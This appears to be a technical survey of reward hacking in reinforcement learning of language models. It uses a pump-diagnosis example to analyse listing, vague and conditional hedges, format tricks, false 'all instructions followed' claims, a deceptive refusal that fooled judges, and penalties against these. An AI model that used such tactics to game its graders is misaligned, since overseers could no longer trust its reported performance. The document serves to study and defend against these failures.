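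Policies have also produced vague answers, which a coherence score can miss. In pilot runs for *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), two models that work with images and text, the policy learned after more than 500 training iterations to answer a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10". It answered a physics question with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Both replies fooled some judges. A coherence term of any of the three kinds would give them full marks, because both are readable and free of contradiction, and each would follow from any sound reasoning about its question.

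The project's final reward system uses both rules and models to check format, style and content. Its developers also recommend testing the reward on the kinds of answers each field produces. A set of answers already known to be lists or to be vague would serve as such a test.

### Separate verdicts for incoherent and hedged replies

A judge can flag incoherence with a category instead of a score. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues trained models to give bad advice. They were studying whether an invented token, introduced in earlier training, could confine such behaviour to one context. The judge rated each reply from 0 to 4 for the property under study, but returned a category if the reply was a refusal, off topic, hedged, incoherent or wrong in a harmless way. The researchers then converted each rating or category into a numerical reward.

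The hedges were disclaimers attached to the advice rather than lists of rival answers. The study also compares kinds of earlier training rather than reward schemes, so it does not estimate how much either verdict reduced hedging. The scheme is still a useful model for listing, because a judge with a separate verdict for uncommitted replies can refuse to credit a readable list without calling it incoherent.

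As with lists caught inside a marker, a negative reward for that verdict lets the judge miss more lists before listing becomes the better strategy. If an identified list earns −1, a single answer earns more on average once the judge identifies over 30 percent of complete lists on the pump question, or over 40 percent on the harder one. These rates are half those needed when an identified list earns 0. The lower reward also makes false alarms worse, since a correct answer that the judge mistakes for a list earns less than a wrong one.

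### Adding a check against a known exploit

*AdvancedIF* (2025) describes training a model to follow complex instructions, using a judge that checked each reply against a list of criteria for the request. The model began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, and the judge gave it credit for them. The developers then added two criteria to every request. The reply had to be free of odd artifacts such as long self-evaluation, and it had to be complete, with no sentence cut off at the end. They report that this fully resolved the problem in their experiments.

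Their reward was 1 only if the reply met every criterion. If the two new criteria had instead added small amounts to a weighted sum, the model could have failed them and still earned a higher reward overall. A developer worried about listing could write a similar criterion that tests commitment directly, without mentioning coherence, such as "Does the reply commit to one cause?" The developers also trained the judge to resist such statements, and they do not separate the effect of that training from the effect of the two criteria.

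Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, added checks to a language-model judge in a different setting, where AI agents use the apps on a simulated phone. A program compares exact details, such as the identity of a contact, and checks the order and timing of the agent's actions. The language model grades only flexible text, such as the wording of a message, with additional checks against hacking. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, the full system agreed with the human label 98 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a language model alone. Of the attempts the full system accepted, 99 percent were successes, compared with 53 percent of those the language model accepted alone.

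That comparison does not isolate the effect of the checks against hacking, and most of the gain may come from the exact comparisons. Its main lesson for listing is that a program should judge whatever it can, because relying less on the language model leaves fewer openings to exploit. For free-text answers like the pump diagnosis, a program can check little beyond the format.

### Making the answer match the reasoning

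In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test of a consistency reward. They trained models on multiple-choice questions in law and medicine, some with several correct options. In a pilot run that rewarded only the final answer, accuracy rose, but so did the share of replies with logical fallacies, from 7 to 31 percent.

Lin and colleagues sorted the mismatches between reasoning and answer into three types. In over-exclusion, the policy rejects every option in its reasoning and then picks one anyway. In a dissociated answer, it settles on some options in its reasoning but picks different ones in its answer. In over-selection, it keeps several options in its reasoning but includes only some of them in its final answer. Over-selection and dissociated answers rose most during ordinary training, and mismatches were more common on questions the policy got wrong.

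Over-selection resembles listing, except that it occurs in the reasoning and not in the final answer. The policy keeps several possible answers open while reasoning, then commits to one because the reward requires it.

To reduce mismatches, Lin and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to identify the options that the policy endorsed in its reasoning. The policy lost reward if those options differed from its final answer or if it did not judge the options clearly in its reasoning. Without the second condition, the policy could avoid contradictions by never judging any option clearly. They therefore began with a short training stage of 500 questions, which taught the policy to assess one option at a time, regardless of whether it was right. They also broke easy questions into separate statements and recombined these into harder questions.

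The table gives averages over law and medicine for a 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Training | Correct answer | Answer matches reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 61.1% | 75.3% | 51.4% |
| Recombined questions only | 61.1% | 82.2% | 55.1% |
| Consistency training only | 59.3% | 91.6% | 56.0% |
| Both techniques | 61.3% | 91.8% | 58.9% |

Consistency training made the policy's answers more consistent, but the policy did not get more questions right. The reported 7.5-point improvement is in answers that are both correct and consistent. Plain accuracy rose by 0.2 points with both techniques and fell by 1.8 points with consistency training alone.

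On the 2,114 legal test questions, the two techniques together reduced mismatched replies from 650 to 124. Replies that were correct and consistent rose from 951 to 1,150, but replies that were wrong and consistent rose from 513 to 840. Much of the effect of training was to produce reasoning that agreed with wrong answers.

A small judge seems to do better with a narrow question than a broad one. Lin and colleagues also had a small model grade the quality of the reasoning directly. This worked well in medicine, but in law the share of matching replies was 68.2 percent, slightly below the 69.3 percent under the ordinary reward. A judge needs little knowledge of either field to identify which options the reasoning endorses, and checking whether a reply gives more than one final cause would be just as simple.

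The experiment could not produce listing in the final answer, because the policy earned correctness credit only for selecting exactly the right options. This rule matters more for listing than the consistency reward does. A policy whose reasoning leaves five causes open can make its reasoning and answer match by narrowing the reasoning to one cause or by listing all five in the answer. Exact grading gives no correctness credit for the list. An LLM judge that accepts lists would give that credit, so the list would earn both rewards, while a single answer after the same reasoning would lose the consistency reward and pass only 40 percent of the time. Used alone, a reward for matching the reasoning could therefore increase listing.

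### Scoring confidence, relevance and coherence together

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, score reasoning in three ways that ignore whether the answer is right. Relevance measures whether the reasoning fits the question and any supporting documents, and whether it leads to the answer. Coherence covers logical consistency, fluency and general quality, as scored by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Confidence uses the probabilities that the policy gave to its own words. It averages their logarithms over the reasoning, so that long exploration isn't penalized. It sums them over the answer, so that every additional uncertain word lowers the score, which is meant to encourage decisive answers.

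To compare the measures, the researchers had three models write reasoning and answers for RewardBench 2, a test in which the model compares candidate responses. For each measure, they kept the highest-scoring reply and checked how often its answer was correct.

| Model | Random choice | Confidence | Relevance | Coherence | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2% | 65.4% | 72.3% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
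| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 63.5% | 63.1% | 66.8% | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 83.2% | 85.1% | 85.5% | 85.7% |

The weights in the last column are 0.1 for confidence, 0.2 for relevance and 0.7 for coherence. Coherence alone did about as well as the weighted sum, and confidence alone did slightly worse than choosing at random. These results may support coherence less strongly than they appear to, because the coherence score came from a model about nine times the size of the ones it was grading, and that model scores overall quality. Its scores may reflect how good the arguments about the subject were, which a test for contradictions would not measure.

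Training on the weighted score also helped. The researchers paired the best-scoring replies with the worst-scoring ones, ignoring correctness, and trained the models to prefer the best-scoring ones. Llama gained 8.8 points on a mathematics test and 7.1 on predicting code output. Training on pairs of correct and incorrect answers gave smaller gains. The researchers report further improvement when they normalised the advantages from the score and from an ordinary correctness reward separately, then added them, much as in *AdaGuard*.

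None of these experiments measured listing, and two of the three scores could favour it. The relevance score measures whether the reasoning entails the answer, which is easier for an "or" list than for any one of its items. The confidence score measures how predictable the answer's words are to the policy. It discourages a list of five causes while lists are unlikely under the policy, since five causes take more words than one, but training can make lists more predictable. If a policy names the bearing with a probability of 0.40, that answer scores about −0.92, the logarithm of the probability. If the policy later learns to write the complete list in a fixed order with a probability of 0.80, the list scores about −0.22, which is higher even though the term is meant to reward decisiveness.

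## What still goes wrong once the penalties are in place

A developer can penalize extra answers, show the judge only a marked final answer, and add a coherence term to the reward. A plain list of all five pump causes should then no longer earn a high reward. But the policy may learn other kinds of replies that earn the same credit, or start to exploit the added terms, and the judges still make mistakes.

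### Lists that don't contradict themselves

A coherence term penalizes a list of conclusions because they conflict. The policy can remove the conflict by giving each conclusion its own condition: "If the pump is hot, the cause is a worn bearing. If it is cool and shakes more at high speed, the cause is a misaligned shaft," and so on. The reply still names all five causes, but a coherence judge might score it 0.9 instead of 0.2.

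When the conditional list scores 0.9 for coherence, the remedies that worked on the plain list no longer work reliably. If the developer adds the coherence score to the correctness credit with weight *w*, the list earns 1.00 + 0.9*w* and the single answer earns 0.40 + *w*. The single answer earns more only if coherence counts more than six times as much as correctness (*w* > 6). Multiplying the two scores also favors the list, 0.90 to 0.40. A coherence threshold would have to be above 0.9 to reject the list, and small errors in the coherence score would then also reject many good single answers. Normalizing coherence separately within each group still works if the list always scores slightly lower than the single answer, but not if they tie.

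Some replies give no useful information but are as coherent as a good answer, so a tie on coherence is the correct verdict. For example, a mechanic trying to find a fault learns nothing from "If the bearing is worn, the bearing; if the shaft is misaligned, the shaft", even though the reply is readable and cannot be false.

The score of 0.9 is an assumption, and no published training run seems to have produced conditional lists in response to a coherence term. But a length limit has failed in a similar way. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video service, with a reward based on how well the new query matches the videos. In a pilot run with a cap on query length, the model learned to append clauses naming several things the user might have meant. The matching system gave slightly higher scores for overlapping words, so the clauses raised the scores of the right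 videos more than those of the wrong ones. The system also cut off long queries before scoring them, so exceeding the cap did not lower the reward. The developers added one penalty that grows as the query exceeds a target length and another for queries that reach the cap. Neither would do much about the pump list, which needs only about fifteen words.

Answers can grow longer without becoming lists. In *SanSi* (2026), training lengthened a model's short factual answers from an average of 2.6 words to 3.6. The share containing the reference answer plus other words rose from 2.0 to 17.5 percent. One reply gave a film title as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" when the reference was just the title. The grader marked 95.6 percent of these longer answers correct, and it classed at most 0.7 percent of all answers as hedged. A length penalty would have punished harmless detail, so a penalty meant to stop listing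 should depend on the number of rival answers instead of the number of words.

Counting each branch of a conditional reply as a separate answer would restore the penalty for listing. Asking the judge whether the reply commits to one cause would detect this kind of listing too. But both remedies would also penalize conditional answers that a mechanic could use.

### When a conditional answer is the right one

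A conditional answer is useful if the reader can check the condition and the condition helps identify the cause. Suppose the pump runs hot in 90 percent of worn-bearing cases and 10 percent of others. A mechanic who checks the temperature and follows the advice "if it's hot, a worn bearing; if not, a misaligned shaft" will be right 58.5 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for "a worn bearing." If the condition has nothing to do with the fault, such as the pump's color, advice naming the same two causes will be right at most 40 percent of the time.

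The judge could therefore grade only the branch that applies. The useful reply would earn 0.585, and adding branches with irrelevant conditions would not raise the score. This requires training data that records whether the pump was hot and a rule against conditions that restate the answer, because "if the shaft is misaligned, the shaft" would always pass. If the question already says the pump was hot, the policy should use that fact and give one answer.

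Some questions call for several answers because they have several meanings. *CondAmbigQA* (2025) tests models on such questions. The required reply is a conditional list that covers every interpretation, states the preconditions separately from the answer, and includes a citation for each statement.

Uncertainty about the answer calls for a different response from ambiguity in the question. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to ask for clarification only if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give. If it can reliably give only one answer, it should give that one, and if it can give none, it should abstain. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) also recommends asking the user when the model's answers vary because the question has several readings, and abstaining when they vary because the model is making things up.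 It adds that the user must be able to answer the model's question.

The pump question has only one meaning but leaves out a fact, so the best reply may be to ask whether the pump is hot. In *AQuA* (2026), two small models trained to handle ambiguous questions about images received one clarifying hint for each of 100 highly ambiguous cases. They then answered 80 and 73 percent correctly, without having to list every possibility first. GPT-5 wrote the hints, so the result shows that a good hint helps, but not whether the models' own questions would have produced one.

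Training alone may not teach a model to ask clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognize ambiguity but usually answer anyway, with answer rates typically above 95 percent. Training mostly reinforces what the policy already does, so it would have few clarifying questions to reinforce. A judge that grades only final answers would also give those questions no credit, so the conditional list would be the closest substitute that can pass.

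### Vague answers in place of lists

With a penalty of 0.30 per extra answer, the complete list earns −0.20, but a single vague answer avoids the penalty. "A fault in the pump's drive system or its fittings" is true in all five cases, so its expected reward equals the rate at which the judge accepts it. It beats naming the bearing if that rate is above 40 percent, or above 20 percent on the harder question with five equally likely causes. The complete list needed the same acceptance rates before the penalty, so the vague answer is now as effective a hack as the list was.

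Policies may move from lists to vague answers when lists are penalized, but this is an inference. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* penalizes both vague diagnoses and long lists, but does not report that one replaced the other. There is better evidence that a developer can predict what a policy will exploit after one route is blocked. Lyu and colleagues blocked one worthless pattern in each of four runs. Exposure (production rate times acceptance rate) correctly predicted which pattern would spread first in three of the runs, while acceptance rate alone did so in none. A developer could measure both rates for vague answers before penalizing lists.

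One defense is to require as much detail as the policy can provide. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) addresses the tendency of models to use generic labels when they classify images. Its method samples several answers for each image and finds the best one. A correct answer earns a reward only if it is at least as specific as the best one. A generic answer can still earn the reward if none of the sampled answers was better.

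On the pump question, suppose the developer samples eight attempts, each naming one cause in proportion to the policy's probabilities. At least one names the true cause about 84 percent of the time. A vague answer would earn credit only in the other 16 percent of cases, while naming the bearing would earn credit in 40 percent. But if the attempts come from a policy that has already become vague, the best attempt will be vague too, and the rule will reward vague answers. Sampling from a copy of the policy saved before training would avoid this.

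Scoring specificity separately is simpler but can be too weak. The judge in *MedUPS* (2026) scores a medical answer 0, 1 or 2 on correctness, specificity, support from the case and completeness, with weights of 3, 1, 2 and 1, for a maximum of 14 points. A vague answer that gets full marks on everything except specificity keeps 12 points, or 0.86 of the maximum reward. A specific wrong answer with good support might get 6 points, or 0.43. With those scores, a specific answer earns more on average only if it is right over 75 percent of the time. If the judge gives the vague answer only 1 for correctness, the threshold falls to 37.5 percent. The researchers chose the weights in advance and did not test others.

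A developer can also add penalties as new exploits appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives a language model groups of replies from training, labelled as higher or lower scoring. The model looks for serious flaws found only in the higher-scoring replies, and can report that it found none. Each flaw becomes a criterion that a judge can check. This could catch a shift to vague answers while some replies still name a specific cause. But once every reply in a group is vague, vagueness no longer distinguishes the higher-scoring replies from the lower-scoring ones.

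### When the policy pursues the auxiliary term itself

A policy can learn to maximize an auxiliary reward term without improving at the task itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a policy that cannot yet solve its problems but can easily learn the required format. Its format reward rises to the maximum while its accuracy stays near zero.

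*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies a term meant to protect reply quality. The policies had to respond to a request while meeting conditions that a program could check, such as including exactly five numbers. The program did not check whether the reply answered the request, and policies trained on these checks alone met more conditions but gave worse answers.

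The researchers reasoned that a good reply should also be likely given the request without the added conditions. They tested a bonus for this:

$$R = r_{\text{ver}} + 0.1\,e^{\ell}$$

Here $r_{\text{ver}}$ is the share of conditions met, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the reply. The policy received the bonus only if it met at least one condition. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the replies' quality from 1 to 10. The table gives the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

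| Training | Conditions met | Quality | Log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Program's verdict only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| With likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| With bonus limited to a range | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The bonus made the replies more likely, but their quality fell even further than without it. The policy wrote long, repetitive text, and the share of distinct pairs of consecutive tokens fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Repetition raises the average likelihood because a phrase is easy to predict once it has appeared.

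The bonus was also small: at the averages in the table, it was worth about 0.02 before training and 0.05 afterwards, compared with 1 for meeting every condition. GRPO may have magnified its effect in groups where every rollout met the same conditions, as it does with small differences in coherence scores.

A coherence score that mostly measures fluency may share this weakness, because predictable text tends to read smoothly. This is an inference, since Yoon and colleagues did not test a coherence judge and their main reward came from a program. A judge that reads the whole reply would probably detect phrases repeated for a thousand tokens, so generic prose seems a more likely result, such as the reply that discusses the pump's service history and operating load without naming a cause.

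The solution that worked was to stop rewarding likelihood beyond a normal level. Before training, Yoon and colleagues had the original model answer each request once with the conditions and once without. The likelihoods of these two replies usually set the lower and upper limits of a range. A reply inside the range earned a fixed bonus of 0.1 if it met any condition. A reply below the range got no bonus, and one above it lost its whole reward. Quality fell to 3.51 when the upper limit was removed, and removing the lower limit reduced it to 2.16, the same as with no bonus.

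Across five model settings, this method kept average quality at 4.59, compared with 4.51 before training and 2.96 after training on the program's verdict alone. But the share of conditions met rose only from 27.0 to 34.6 percent, compared with 44.9 percent after training on the verdict alone. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model did worse. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality left the share of conditions met at 23.0 percent, barely above its starting point.

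This supports the earlier suggestion to give no extra reward for coherence above a threshold. Yoon and colleagues also tried a threshold with an LLM judge, giving the fixed bonus to replies the judge scored above its average. With the stronger of two judges, two models reached quality scores of 5.43 and 5.32, compared with 5.23 and 4.95 for the likelihood range. The evaluation may have favored the judge-trained policies because it used the same grading prompt as training, although with a different model.

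Another option is to make correctness outweigh every other term in the reward. In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), training on rubric scores alone pushed the average reply past 8,192 tokens after 100 steps, so the researchers added a dominant term for a correct final answer. This reduces the gain from raising an auxiliary score, but it helps against listing only if the correctness judge rejects lists. If the judge accepts them, a larger correctness term increases the reward for listing. In an early run of the same project, the correctness judge accepted meaningless placeholders as final answers, and the policy was soon producing little else.

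### Replies that only look better

The headings and invented context described in *When the Judge Gets Played* came from one of 16 runs, which combined four models with four reward mixtures. In that run, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o graded the answers using the SimpleQA instructions, which already required it to reject any answer that contradicted the reference.

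Little changed for about 400 steps. Then the judged accuracy on SimpleQA questions, which were not used in training, jumped from about 5 percent to about 95 percent within a few hundred steps. The researchers searched 150 replies sampled from the end of training for the reference answer or its main words. GPT-4o had marked 31.3 percent of the replies correct, but only 6.7 percent contained either. Of the replies marked correct, 85 percent contained neither. The post's summary applies the 6.7 percent to the replies marked correct, but its table shows that the figure covers all 150 replies. The post also doesn't explain why the final sample scored so far below the 95 percent on the training curve.

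GPT-4o's mistakes were consistent. It graded the same SimpleQA replies five times and marked 32 to 34 percent of them correct each time, so averaging several of its verdicts would not have removed the error.

The researchers tested whether layout was responsible by having GPT-4o add headings, bullets and other structure to existing replies without changing the answers, then grade them again. They repeated the test with a newer OpenAI model doing the reformatting. The figures are the shares of replies marked correct.

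| Replies | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Untrained model, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Exploiting run, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Exploiting run, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the untrained model's score in every comparison. It lowered the exploiting run's score in three of four, which suggests that this run had already learned a layout close to what the judge scores highly. On SimpleQA, the exploiting run gained 10 points, about as much as the untrained model.

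In this test, the models that reformatted the replies probably had more factual knowledge than the small policy, and they may have corrected some answers despite the instruction. The post does not report how many reformatted replies contained the reference answer. The newer model's larger gains would fit either explanation.

The researchers then switched to a short prompt that asks only whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference, and they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts. They saw no further reward hacking in many later runs. The new question is also better suited to catching listing, because a list of five possible causes does not mean the same as one cause. But the original problem appeared in only one run of 16. If each later run had the same 1-in-16 chance of reward hacking, it would take 47 clean runs to bring the probability of seeing none by luck below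 5 percent, and the post does not give the number of later runs.

Showing the judge only an extracted final answer would also have hidden most of the headings and the invented context, which is a strong argument for a format term even when the policy isn't listing possible answers.

The jump on unfamiliar questions fits Yue's finding that a policy carries a rewarded form of answer over to new questions, while the grader's mistakes about individual answers hardly carry over. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. When the grader rewarded long answers, however, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Yue did not reward lists, but listing is also a form that works on any question, so the result supports the earlier suspicion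 that listing carries over too.

A policy can also learn to state that its replies meet the criteria. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy trained on rubrics did this increasingly often, even when the replies lacked the requested explanation, and the judge could give them high scores. The researchers searched for typical phrases to flag these replies, then had a judge grade them again with instructions to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. This catches unsupported claims, but it wouldn't catch a list, because the judge can quote "misaligned shaft" from a reply that names all five causes.

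### Why a stronger judge is not enough

In earlier work, first posted in 2025, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge of mathematics answers to improve it. Among answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, the judge now accepted 62 percent of the correct ones, up from 49 percent, and 73 percent of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68 percent. But it also accepted 35 percent of replies that merely asserted that the answer was correct, up from 22 percent.

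The policy trained with the improved judge reached a best average score of 55.6 on mathematics tests, compared with 57.3 using the original judge and 55.0 using rules alone. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge eventually collapsed into producing single symbols and gibberish.

Larger judges usually accepted fewer worthless answers, but training also mattered. A 72-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics accepted 12.0 percent of them on average, compared with 1.2 percent for a general model of the same size. The most robust judges gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning first. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with one of these judges, the policy's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment.

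One recommended design uses rules where they are accurate, adds a model to check the answers that the rules reject, and favors a model that gives its verdict directly. This combination offers little protection against listing. A strict rule would reject "the bearing, the shaft, the bolts, the impeller or the controller," but the list would then go to the model, which might accept it.

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about reasoning. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the standard and trained smaller judges to imitate its marks. All the judges that gave a mark directly led to severe reward hacking. Larger ones delayed it and allowed a higher peak, but neither the largest, with 14 billion parameters, nor a penalty for drifting from the original policy prevented it.

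A judge's agreement with the standard poorly predicted how training with it would turn out. When the 14-billion-parameter judge also received rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b, it scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement, but the policy still exploited it. A reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters scored 89.3, and gpt-oss-120b rated the policies trained with it highly. Reasoning judges that had not learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning did no better than direct judges.

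One policy trained with a reasoning judge earned high marks with a deceptive refusal, which the researchers found in every one of the more than 100 examples they examined. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test, GPT-4.1 chose this 8-billion-parameter policy's replies over the baseline model's about 90 percent of the time, close to the 92 percent for OpenAI's o3. The researchers rewrote the grading prompt several times to target the trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. A critic model trained to satisfy such a judge could also learn to deceive it.

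The two studies' results differ partly because their judges had different tasks. Huang and colleagues' judges compared a short answer with a known one, while Liu and colleagues' judges rated open-ended replies without a reference. Listing is closer to the first case, since the judge is given the true cause and is therefore harder to persuade. But a complete list contains the correct answer, unlike the worthless strings that Huang and colleagues tested, so a judge that rejects every such string may still accept the list.

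Newer judges can also be fooled. Lyu and colleagues tested two recent Qwen models with the same prompt. One, with 35 billion parameters, accepted one worthless string on 84.7 percent of problems. The other, a slightly later release with 27 billion parameters, accepted each of the fourteen strings tested on at most 1.5 percent of problems.

Combining judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Yue found that when one of four judges from different companies rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time. Policies trained on a majority vote of five judges refused to answer 85 and 95 percent of the questions about capitals of former states that they had answered correctly before training. In these cases the judges wrongly rejected answers, so the results do not measure how often judges agree in accepting a list. But if several judges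 are given the same loose instruction to look for the reference answer, they will probably all accept a list that contains it.

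## Penalising lists without punishing honest uncertainty

Most of the defenses so far lower the reward for uncommitted replies, and an honest statement of uncertainty can look like one. "Most likely a worn bearing, at about 40 percent, with a misaligned shaft next at 25" mentions two causes. If the judge subtracts 0.30 for the second, the policy can avoid the penalty by writing "The vibration comes from a worn bearing." That diagnosis will still be right about 40 percent of the time, but the mechanic will no longer know how uncertain it is. The opposite mistake is to give no penalty for declining to answer, which can teach the policy never to answer.

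### A reward that ignores whether there is an answer

Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, presented at a 2026 ICML workshop, is an example of the second mistake. They rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for a weighted sum of the reply's citation count, legal-term count and length. This reward never compared the reply with the right answer, so the result does not show what a policy does under a correctness judge.

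| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of replies with a properly formatted answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Multiplying 0.109 by 0.657 gives 0.072, so the missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy. The rise from 0.556 to 0.657 is much less certain. So few answers are left that the 95 percent interval around 0.657 runs from 0.49 to 0.79. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the same measure fell from 54.2 to 20.0 percent (one right answer out of five).

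Sahoo and Shenk also prove a proposition about such rewards. They assume that the model can write equally long, citation-heavy text whether or not it ends with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". A policy that never answers then earns at least as much as any policy whose replies share its surface features, and more than one that sometimes gives a short, plain answer. Non-commitment is optimal in this sense, but the proposition doesn't show that leaving out the answer raises the reward, because a long reply that ends with an answer earns exactly as much as the same reply without one.

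In the experiment, the length limit probably broke the tie. Replies could have at most 256 tokens, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end, but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words. Replies averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so the limit must have cut many of them off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk did not test the trained model with a higher limit, so it is unclear whether it had learned to avoid answering or ran out of tokens.

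They propose several remedies but did not test them. One is to subtract about 0.5 when the answer is missing. Another is to add a correctness term, which would have to be worth more than 2 for a bare correct answer to compete with a long essay. They also suggest asking for the answer first and capping the length reward below the token limit.

Under a correctness judge, silence pays only if the auxiliary terms are large, as they were with the coherence term of weight 1.

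### Paying for "I don't know"

If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, the policy should always guess. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead trained two small models on medical and mathematics questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and an adjustable *r* for "I don't know". Answering then earns more on average than saying "I don't know" only if the probability of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2.

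With *r* at 0, the policy should answer only when its best answer has a probability above 50 percent. Naming the bearing on the pump question earns −0.20 on average, so the policy should abstain. With *r* at −0.5, the threshold drops to 25 percent, and the policy should name the bearing. It should still abstain on the harder question, where each of the five causes has a probability of 0.20.

Rewarding abstention can also make listing less attractive. With *r* at 0, a complete list on the harder question must have a higher expected reward than both "I don't know" and a single guess to be the best choice, so the judge must accept more than half of such lists instead of more than 20 percent. If the judge accepts every list, however, the list earns 1, and abstaining would match that only if it earned as much as a correct answer.

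The policy might earn the reward for abstaining on questions it could have answered. *Abstain-R1*, by Zhai, Liang and Kang, makes that harder by requiring the policy to identify what is missing, as well as abstain, when the information given cannot settle a question. On the pump question, that could be whether the pump runs hot.

### Scoring a stated confidence

A policy can also give its best answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it assigns 40 percent confidence, 40 percent are right. In RLCR, the policy gives one answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and earns

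$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The squared error is known as the Brier score, after a measure for weather forecasts.

If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward reaches its maximum of *p*² when *q* equals *p*. The table shows the policy's reward for naming the bearing at various levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | On average |
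|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.07 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.20 |

Bluffing therefore loses more than it gains. The reward also favours naming the most probable cause, since naming the shaft with an honest confidence of 0.25 earns only 0.06. Damani and colleagues prove that both properties hold in general.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. Training on correctness alone gave an error of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0 percent, while RLCR gave an error of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1 percent. On mathematics, the error was 0.26 after training on correctness alone and 0.10 after RLCR,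 with almost the same accuracy.

The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. The error averaged 0.21 over six other tests with RLCR, compared with 0.46 for correctness training and 0.40 for the untrained model. The reward mattered much more than the prompt. When the researchers asked the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

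### When the confidence term backfires

The RLCR reward is sensitive to how its two parts are weighted. If a developer multiplies the squared error by 2 to discourage overconfidence, naming the bearing with an honest confidence of 0.40 earns −0.08 on average. Replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so giving up scores better whenever the best answer is less than 50 percent likely to be correct.

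Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in training in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, using a 3-billion-parameter model and a similar version of HotpotQA. When they doubled the weight on the squared error, accuracy was 9.6 percent on hard questions and 53.0 percent on easy ones, compared with 21.0 and 62.7 percent under correctness training. Accuracy fell to about zero on one mathematics dataset but hardly changed on another. At the original weight of 1, HotpotQA accuracy stayed close to that of correctness training, and their theory shows that deliberate failure does not increase the reward at any weight up to 1. When the reward consisted only of the squared error, the model answered almost nothing correctly on any dataset.

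GRPO can undermine the incentive even at the right weight, for the same reason that it can favor a list with a lower expected reward. Suppose all eight rollouts name the bearing, seven with confidence 0.40 and one with 0.10. The cautious rollout scores higher whenever the bearing is not at fault, so its average advantage is again +0.53, and training pushes the stated confidence below the true probability. Tan and colleagues avoided this by not dividing by the standard deviation. *ConfClip* (2025) describes a related problem on hard questions, where normalization can favor wrong answers with low confidence, and restricts the range of the reward to limit the effect.

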